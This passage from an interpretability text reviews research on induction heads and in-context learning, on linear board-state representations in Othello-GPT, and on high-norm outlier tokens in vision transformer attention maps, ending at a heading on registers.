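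A plot of the previous-token head alone would be misleading. It shows a head that attends one position back, which looks like a simple way of using the previous word to predict the next. The head's more important function in this circuit is to supply information that directs another head's attention, and its own plot doesn't show this.

The induction head's plot doesn't show which mechanism is at work either, because another mechanism would produce the same stripe. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this alternative in some heads in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. In it, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position. The later head moves that position forward by one and attends to whatever is there.

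### What the stripe leaves out

A head can attend to a token without copying it. In a language with only two tokens, X and Y, two heads could have identical attention plots but opposite effects on the output. The first head copies whichever token it attends to by adding 2 to that token's score, while the second adds 2 to the score of the other token.

The difference is in the second set of weights, the matrix called M earlier. Elhage and colleagues multiplied it by the matrices that translate tokens into vectors and back. The result, C, lists how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, C has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read directly.

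They summarised it by its eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of C if some mixture of tokens v satisfies Cv = λv. When λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the scores of the same mixture, which is a kind of copying. The summary is

Σλ / Σ|λ|

which equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and is near 0 if positive and negative ones balance. In the two-token language, the copying head has eigenvalues of 2 and 2, for a summary of 1. The swapping head has 2 and −2, for a summary of 0.

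The eigenvalues can all be positive even when attending to a token lowers that token's score. For example, if attending to X changes the scores of X and Y by −1 and −3, and attending to Y changes them by +2 and +4, the matrix of these changes has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

Induction heads are not the only heads that copy. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model also did. Those heads can repeat text crudely, attending to a word only where it could plausibly come next. Reading their weights also revealed a fault that plots would not. A head's attention depends on both the current token and the attended one, but its effect on the output depends only on the attended one. If a head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep …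 in bay" and "keep … at mind".

For the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues applied the summary to both C and the matching matrix W. An induction head should score high on both, since it has to match identical tokens and then copy. All the heads they had identified as induction heads fell in the extreme corner of the plot where both values are high.

They raise the objection that this is circular, because they chose these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, and W describes that same connection. They answer that a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and that it gave no reason to expect copying. This is a good answer because the test could have failed, though a random set of matrices is an easy baseline to beat.

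The diagram that had singled out the heads later turned out to be wrong. It was supposed to measure how strongly heads were connected in general, but a bug in the team's software made it measure something close to what an induction head does with a previous-token head. It therefore exaggerated that connection and hid others. The corrected diagram still shows the connection, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still holds, but the previous-token connection is not the only significant one in the model, as had been claimed.

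Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who was outside the team, provided better evidence in a comment published with the Olsson and colleagues paper. He replaced attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealised ones written by hand, and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head they recovered. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attends exactly one position back recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65 per cent. Also matching on the last two tokens, so that A B predicts whatever followed A B before, recovered another 10 per cent.

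This experiment is the closest equivalent here to the hand-built curve detectors. It shows that the stripe is most of what matters about the induction head's attention, and that the simple explanation leaves out about a quarter. However, it tests only the attention patterns, since Scherlis left the copying weights unchanged.

### From copying to in-context learning

Induction heads apply the rule "A B … A, so B", which helps a model predict repeated names. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts.

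They measured this with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that uses the earlier text well has a lower loss at token 500, so its score is negative. A score of −0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

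"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 models through training. Early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap between the models' loss at the 50th token of the context and at the 500th jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In the same window, heads with high prefix-matching scores formed and a bump appeared in the loss curve. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump.

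In the Harry Potter passage, the first "Mrs Potter" comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". During this window, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted "Dursley". This error is especially informative because it is exactly what a copying rule would produce, whereas an improvement on repeated text could have many causes.

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated the strength of each. The ratings below are for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. "Neuron layers" are the layers of ordinary neurons that all practical language models contain.

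| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with neuron layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
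| The same heads do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models behave alike | – | – | Analogy |

They rate the causal evidence for the more modest claim, that induction heads contribute something, as strong in both kinds of small model, and the evidence in large models as medium.

The timing alone could be explained by a common cause. Perhaps the models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. The large models also had only about 15 saved snapshots each, so two changes occurring between the same pair of snapshots is weaker evidence that they are connected.

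To go beyond timing, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. They mixed each position's key with the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts separately for each head. This hands the model the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and models with two layers showed it earlier than before. This counts against the idea that the jump depends on combining layers in general. It shows less about large models, which have room for many other mechanisms.

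Ablation gives the strongest evidence. The researchers removed one head at a time from the small models and their snapshots, for more than 50,000 ablations in all. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Each ablation deleted a head's output but kept every attention pattern as it was in the intact model. This isolates the copying step, but it also means that removing a previous-token head would seem to do little harm, since that head matters mainly by changing a later head's attention.

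The ablations also exposed a weakness in the score, which can improve when a model is damaged. Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from copying, which widens the gap between early and late tokens. They ran no ablations on the large models because of the cost.

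For large models, they relied partly on examples. They define an induction head by two scores on random tokens, prefix matching and copying. The copying score measures how much of the head's positive effect on the output goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a model with 13 billion parameters, three heads with high prefix-matching scores turned out to do quite different things:

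| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the word in the earlier sentence whose meaning should come next. Its stripe leaves the diagonal where the languages differ in word order. For the third head, the text consisted of made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Attention that ignored the type would put about 25 per cent there, because the four types of line appear in random order.

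These examples show that the literal rule can be a special case of something more flexible. They also show that the stripe is weak evidence of copying. The translation head matches prefixes better than the literal copier does, but its direct effect on the output is only weakly to copy. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Three heads chosen by hand from a large model cannot show how much of in-context learning such heads perform.

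The argument from continuity has a similar problem. The curves for small and large models look alike, but the heads form in different places. In small attention-only models, they form in the last layer, where they can affect only the model's output. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most of them form before the halfway point, and many later layers can use their results.

### Few-shot tasks and larger models

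The term "in-context learning" is also ambiguous. Many researchers use it to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, followed by a new case. Olsson and colleagues knew of this usage but chose to measure the difference in loss because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks.

That choice made the score a poor guide to few-shot ability, which is generally much better in larger models. After the early jump, the score was about 0.4 for every model, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted every token better, but they gained nearly all of that advantage near the beginning of the text, much of it within the first ten tokens.

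Later research has examined both how the heads form and what they do in few-shot tasks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on synthetic data and held chosen activations fixed throughout training, so that they could supply part of the circuit in advance and see how the rest developed. They found that several induction heads form and their effects add together, and that three smaller circuits have to combine before performance abruptly improves. The experiments go beyond the coincidence in time and give a causal account of the improvement, at least for a task that the heads are well suited to solve. They were not designed to measure how much the heads contribute in a large language model.

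*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports ablations in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of the heads, chosen for their induction behaviour, reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32 per cent, to near the level of guessing. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of having examples in the prompt. These results support the view of Olsson and colleagues with causal evidence from larger models than any they ablated.

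In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) concluded instead that few-shot performance depended mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads. The output of a function-vector head encodes which task the examples illustrate, such as "give the antonym". Researchers find these heads by inserting their output into a prompt with uninformative examples and checking whether the model then does the task. The result held across 12 language models and was stronger in the larger ones.

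The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a head can be both an induction head and a function-vector head. Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores may therefore also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared those that also ranked high as function-vector heads, few-shot performance fell much less. They also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, so the stripe that appears during the early jump may belong to a head that later does something else.

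They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, by Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), casts doubt on whether induction is necessary for this. They trained models without any reward for predicting tokens that an induction head could have got right. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but did about as well as normally trained models on tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Some induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out a smaller role for them.

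The translation example also has a rival explanation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a separate group of heads that copy the meanings of whole words rather than single tokens. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Translation depended on the word-level heads. This result fits the translation head's low copying score and suggests that prefix matching on random tokens groups together heads that have different functions.

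It is well established that transformers reliably form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, and that in small attention-only models these heads provide most of the help that earlier tokens give in predicting later ones. The evidence includes weights, ablations and hand-written attention patterns as well as plots. It is also well established that induction heads matter for some tasks in much larger models, especially tasks that require copying or matching a pattern exactly.

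Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but had only correlational evidence at that scale. The hypothesis now looks weaker for few-shot tasks, where the best comparison suggests that function-vector heads contribute more. It may still hold for the difference in loss between early and late tokens, which is what Olsson and colleagues measured.

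## Board-state probes in Othello models

Anyone who plots an induction head's attention on repeated text can see its stripe, but to draw a game board from a network's activations, researchers must first suspect that the board is there, label a large number of positions and train a probe for each square. The first board pictures, from a model of the game Othello, therefore came at the end of an investigation. But a later drawing from the same model led to a discovery that overturned part of what the probes had seemed to show.

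### A model trained on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a language model only memorises which tokens tend to follow which, or represents the process that produces them. Earlier researchers had trained a model on chess games and concluded from its moves that it kept track of the board, but they had not looked for a representation of the board inside the model. Li and colleagues chose Othello because it has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise.

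In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial calculation.

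Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and a vector of 512 numbers at each position. Its tokens are the 60 squares on which players can place discs, since the four central squares hold discs from the start. The model receives a list of moves and predicts the next one. Its input does not describe the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on games from a collection of about 140,000 between human players, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

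The version trained on synthetic games made an illegal move its top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the version trained on human games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

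### Decoding the squares

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of weights and picks the answer with the highest score. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, with a layer of ReLU neurons between the activations and the scores. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer, which can be compared with always guessing "empty", which would be wrong about half the time.

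| Model under study | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Probes on the untrained model beat guessing because even random weights preserve some information about which moves the players have made. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one is essential because a non-linear probe can do some calculation of its own. A powerful enough probe could read the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch, so its accuracy would not be evidence that the model represents the board. Here the same kind of probe was accurate on the trained model but not on the untrained one, so training must have made the board state easier to extract from the activations.

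The control doesn't show whether training led the model to represent the board itself or something simpler from which the probe could work out the board. Li and colleagues favoured the first explanation. They also concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear, because linear probes had done little better on the trained model than on an untrained one.

### Editing the decoded board

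Even a perfect probe could be recovering information that the model never uses. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a position, chose one square, and changed the activations until the probe reported a different disc there. If x is the activation vector and B′ the desired board, they repeatedly applied

x ← x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's answer is from B′ and α sets the size of each step. They then let the model finish its calculation and checked whether its predictions were legal on the edited board.

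Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back, presumably because it drew on earlier information that the edit had not touched. They got the best results by starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later layer. Edits that started earlier disturbed layers where the model's representation of the board was not yet reliable, and edits that started near the end left too little computation for the predictions to change.

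They scored each case by comparing the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves. Each illegal move in the model's list counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from it. For example, if the edited board has eight legal moves and the model's top eight include seven of them, there are two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move omitted.

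| 1,000 edited boards of each kind | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 per cent of the edits produced exactly the right list of moves. The unreachable boards are the more impressive test because no game could have led to them, so the model could not have learned the correct moves by associating them with positions in its training data.

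These edits support the claim that the model uses the board information in its activations, whereas the probes alone could show only that the activations respond to the board. Some doubt remains because an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, and adjusting hundreds of numbers by gradient descent to change one disc may alter other information too. The edits also test only the next move.

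### What the drawn boards contributed

Once the edits worked, Li and colleagues could use them to draw what they call latent saliency maps. They took the model's top prediction, edited each disc on the board in turn, and calculated

saliency of square s = p₀ − pₛ

where p₀ is the probability of the predicted move before the edit and pₛ its probability afterwards. They then coloured the board by these values. In the model trained on synthetic games, the highest values nearly always fell on the discs that made the move legal. In the model trained on human games, many other squares also had high values, as one might expect if good moves depend on the whole position.

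*Reflections on Qualitative Research* criticised ordinary saliency maps because most of their structure comes from the input image. The Othello maps can't get their structure this way, since the input contains no board. But they can miss squares that matter. If a move traps three discs in a row, only the first lights up, because recolouring the second still leaves the first trapped, so the move stays legal. If a move traps discs along two different lines, recolouring a disc in one of them also leaves the move legal and may have little effect. A dark square may therefore still matter to the prediction in combination with others.

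Most of the pictures in the paper show results the researchers already had. They posed the question, chose the three labels and trained the probes before there was any board to look at. A drawing of the decoded board is easier to take in than the error rates, but it adds nothing else to them. The saliency maps come closer to a discovery, because nobody had measured how the information used by the two versions of the model differed. Even so, the evidence came from the editing experiments, and the maps made the pattern easy to see.

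Retellings can obscure this order. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling example of an internal model of something external. It illustrates this with a story in which you hear a creature call out legal Othello moves, then find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. In the actual experiment, the researchers supplied the grid themselves by arranging the outputs of 64 separate probes in the layout of the board.

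Li and colleagues did make one plot in which a grid could have appeared by itself. They projected the weight vector of each square's probe using principal component analysis, then connected the points for neighbouring squares. The result looks somewhat like a bent board for the trained models and like a jumbled board for the untrained one, so part of the shape must come from correlations between neighbouring squares in the games. The researchers sensibly treat it as something to study further.

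### "Mine" and "theirs"

Neel Nanda found the result suspicious. He expected networks to store features as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can read, and thought gradient descent through a non-linear probe was so powerful that it could easily mislead. Before Nanda investigated, Chris Olah predicted that the non-linear probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly non-linear. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda settled the question in about 20 hours of work.

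This time Nanda began by plotting attention patterns. He noticed heads that attended only to every other move, but didn't see why that mattered. He then compared two games that differed only in their last move, copying activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the prediction for square C0. Copying the activation of a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored about three-quarters of the difference. (He numbered columns and layers from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth of the model's eight layers.)

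To see what activated this neuron, he averaged the boards from the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where it responded most strongly. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, while others had the reverse, so the colours tended to cancel out. He then swapped the colours on every second move, so that they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The new average showed that D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 one of the player's own. These discs make C0 a legal move, since a disc placed there traps the one on D1.

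Nanda guessed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. He thought the model might instead represent whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent. Without further checks on individual neurons, he trained a linear probe with these new labels and found that it worked.

The algebra shows why the old labels had defeated a linear probe. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product mp:

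| Player to move (p) | Owner of the disc (m) | Colour (mp) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | Mine, +1 | Black, +1 |
| Black, +1 | Theirs, −1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Mine, +1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Theirs, −1 | Black, +1 |

Suppose a linear probe calculates am + bp + d and outputs "black" if the total is positive. To classify both black rows correctly, it needs a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0. Adding these gives d > 0. To classify both white rows correctly, it needs −a + b + d < 0 and a − b + d < 0, which add to give d < 0. Since d cannot be both positive and negative, a linear probe given only m and p cannot recover the colour.

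A probe with a hidden layer can compute mp, because mp = |m + p| − 1 and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probes had learned something like this. If so, the probes were finishing the calculation themselves, as Olah had predicted, but they started from a board state that the model had already computed.

Relabelling solves the problem because the target is now m itself. The new labels add no information about the board, since anyone who knows the move number can usually tell whose turn it is and convert one set of labels into the other. If this explanation is right, a linear probe for colour should work when it is trained only on black's turns or only on white's turns, because p is then constant and colour equals either m or −m. The two probes should also point in opposite directions. Nanda confirmed both predictions.

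### Linear probes and linear edits

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the comparison systematically, using Li and colleagues' model trained on synthetic games:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common contents of each square | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
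| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The 75 per cent in the second row is about what the algebra implies. Roughly half the squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about three-quarters of the time. The control using linear probes on an untrained model is less convincing, because those probes scored only 34 to 37 per cent, which is worse than the simple guess in the first row.

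*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a better baseline, which predicts the board from where each player placed discs and ignores later colour changes. In this replication, the linear probe for black and white was 74.5 per cent accurate, which is worse than the baseline, so placement alone explains its success. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 98.6 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The model therefore computes which discs have been flipped, which is the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

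With the right labels, editing the board also became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations,

x ← x + αd

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty". For changing a disc's owner, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent. For removing a disc, it reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also reports nearly perfect edits with simple linear methods.

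The scores are only slightly better than before, but the evidence is stronger because a fixed direction has to work in many positions, whereas gradient descent can search for any combination of changes that happens to work. Nanda's first edits were a handful of case studies that needed some adjustment of α, so the test on 1,000 cases was an improvement. The researchers still had to edit several layers to get good results.

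The linear representation also let researchers trace how the model computes parts of the board. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there, and Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on this information. Their output for a played square points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction, with an average similarity of −0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1. A probe for empty squares was 76.8 per cent accurate before these heads and 98.9 per cent accurate after them. Some heads attend only to the player's own moves and others only to the opponent's, a pattern Nanda had seen in his early plots but not recognised as a clue.

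*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT, so the new coding isn't specific to one model. The new coding also shows that a linear probe can fail because of the labels it uses. Li and colleagues correctly found that their linear probes could not recover colour, but the model did represent the board linearly, under labels they hadn't tried.

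### Does the model need the board?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Andrew Lee tested this by comparing the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's predictions were all legal. If the account is complete, the probes should get the board right at an earlier layer than the one where the predictions become legal.

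In the first half of the game, the model usually computes the whole board before the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, it often computes the legal moves first, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Finding a legal move doesn't require knowing every square, so Lee also tried requiring only 90 per cent of the board, or only the squares that make each move legal, but the pattern remained. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

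Edits late in the game still work, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore responds to its board representation even in positions where it seems able to find the moves without it. Successful edits in the original experiment show that this representation can determine the model's predictions, but not that the model always relies on it.

### Rules or a collection of shortcuts

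Much of the later dispute is about what "world model" means. Li and colleagues used the term for an understandable representation of whatever produces the data. On that definition, a board state that probes can read and later layers use is good evidence of a world model. Other researchers have also required the model to calculate the board by general rules, behave consistently over long sequences of moves, or use the board in new tasks.

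*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by researchers in a training programme led by Nanda, addresses the first of these demands. The researchers found evidence of many separate rules for trapped discs, each covering a few squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it everywhere on the board. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". No shifted version of this rule applies elsewhere on the board. The neuron is also sometimes wrong, because it responds even if the discs on B4 or C4 were not the opponent's, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

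They also looked for neurons like Nanda's number 1393, which respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements. Neurons in three of the later layers recognised 75 per cent of them almost perfectly, and 91 per cent by a slightly looser standard. In most of the layers where these neurons occur, removing one lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5 per cent. In the last layer, removal raised it by 15 per cent, so neurons there seem to suppress the prediction.

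The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't. The model's computation may therefore be messier than a decoded board suggests. The board looks the same whether the model computed it with one general rule or with hundreds of local rules that partly cancel each other's mistakes.

The local rules may not be a defect. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the finished board for the previous move. A transformer can't do this, because if a layer finishes the board for move 20, the earlier layers can't use it to process move 21. One commenter on the report, who had tried to find the best algorithm for this architecture, thought that a collection of heuristics might be close to optimal. It is also hard to see why a board calculated this way should count as less of a representation if it is accurate.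 The difference should show up in unusual positions, where local rules are more likely to fail together.

### Tests that look further ahead

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking whether the next move is legal is a weak test. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven would choose legally in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it contains no information about the board.

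Two proposed tests use sequences of several moves instead of single moves. If two different lists of moves lead to the same board, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, the model should allow some continuation after one list that it rejects after the other, and that continuation should be legal only on the first board. The sequence that distinguishes two boards may be many moves long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

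Vafa and colleagues studied transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. The models chose a valid next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models also failed when forced to take detours. The researchers report that language models of Othello can also do very well on some tasks even when what they have learned is far from the true rules of the game.

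This exposes a gap in the earlier evidence, since Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both scored their edits only on the next move, but it doesn't refute their findings. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that predicted the next move perfectly in every position would also be right about all longer sequences, so any inconsistency must come from positions where the model makes mistakes. A model can use a mostly accurate board and still make enough of these mistakes to fail a coherence test.

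*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defends the stronger interpretation. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with about seven billion parameters. After training on all the synthetic games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Playing two legal moves requires no plan, although Yuan and Søgaard connect this result with long-term planning. The higher error rate fits Vafa and colleagues' warning that testing single moves makes these models look better than they are.

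Their main evidence is that different models learn similar representations. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the results matched. For the synthetic games, similarity ranged from 74 to 93 per cent when they used matched positions to find the map, and from 73 to 97 per cent when they didn't. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

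That claim is hard to accept. Two models trained on the same lists of moves could be similar because both represent the latest move or the stage of the game, and the comparison doesn't isolate how they represent the board. The models compared had also been trained on only 20,000 games each. After that training, GPT-2 made illegal moves 27 per cent of the time on the synthetic games and BART, another of the seven, 32 per cent, yet their similarity was 93 per cent. Models can therefore be very similar without having learned the rules well. The experiments show that many architectures can learn to play legally, but they include no edits to test whether the models use a representation of the board.

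*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a model that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something else. The researchers gave models small sets of new training examples with randomly generated outputs and examined how the models extended them to other positions. A model that relies on the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and should be able to treat them differently if they don't. Models that made legal moves nearly 100 per cent of the time did poorly on this test, and worse than similar models did on a simpler problem.

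This is a demanding standard, because a model can use a representation for one task without relying on it in another. But it matters for the broader hope that predicting tokens will give models knowledge they can apply elsewhere. Nanda points out that Othello-GPT is also an unusually favourable case, because a single, exact representation of the board is enough to solve its task, and the model can use about 128 of its 512 dimensions for it. A language model has many more things to represent and can often rely on simpler shortcuts, so success in Othello shows that such a representation can form but is only weak evidence of how often it does.

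## Outlier tokens in vision transformer attention maps

Unlike the Othello boards, attention maps of vision transformers were already in routine use when researchers noticed unexpected bright spots over empty parts of the photograph. Because the spots looked like a defect, researchers could test an explanation for them by using it to remove the spots.

### Patches and the map drawn over them

A vision transformer cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives

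N = HW / P²

patches. An image 224 pixels on each side yields 256 patches when P is 14. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds a second vector for the patch's position, and treats the results as a sequence of tokens. Most of the models discussed here also have a class token for the whole image, like the CLIP encoders described earlier.

An attention map is the class token's row of an attention pattern, and it shows how much the class token attends to each patch. Researchers usually average this row over all the heads in the last layer, arrange the values in the same layout as the patches and colour them. A map that is bright over a dog and dark elsewhere suggests that the model is using the dog.

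DINO, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels or captions, became known for clean maps of this kind. The LOST algorithm used DINO's internal features to find objects without labelled examples. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that LOST did surprisingly badly with DINO's successor, DINOv2, which was otherwise very good at tasks requiring local detail. DINOv2's attention maps had a few very bright spots, mostly on plain background. The paper also reports similar spots in DeiT-III, which learned from labelled images, and in OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, but not in the original DINO.

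### Unusually long vectors

The team then looked for a number that would identify the spots. They found one in the norm, or length, of each patch's final vector:

|x| = √(Σₖ xₖ²)

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had norms below 100, while those at the spots had norms roughly ten times higher. The two groups were distinct enough for the team to set a cutoff of 150 by hand. About 2.4 per cent of tokens exceeded it, or about six in an image of 256 patches.

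By this definition, the outliers separate from the other patches around layer 15 of the model's 40, and only after a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest have them. The DINO model used for comparison was smaller than those three, so its size may partly explain its clean maps. But OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have outliers at that smaller size. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers.

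The team checked the impression that the spots fall on plain background by comparing each patch with its four neighbours before the first transformer layer. Patches that later became outliers were unusually similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall would be. In the official DINOv2 model, the outliers also formed vertical stripes. The team traced the stripes to how the training code resized the position vectors, and correcting this removed the stripes but not the outliers.

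### What the probes recovered

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what information the outliers contain. Some probes predicted the patch's position or pixels, and others predicted the category of the whole image.

| Probe on the largest DINOv2 model | Ordinary patch | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
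| ImageNet category, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft type, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car type, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Outlier tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do. The results for aircraft and cars are striking because a patch of empty sky contains very little information about which aircraft is in the photograph, so that information must have come from other patches through attention.

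The team hypothesised that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their contents, and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probe results support the claim about storage, but they don't show that later layers retrieve the stored information.

### Registers

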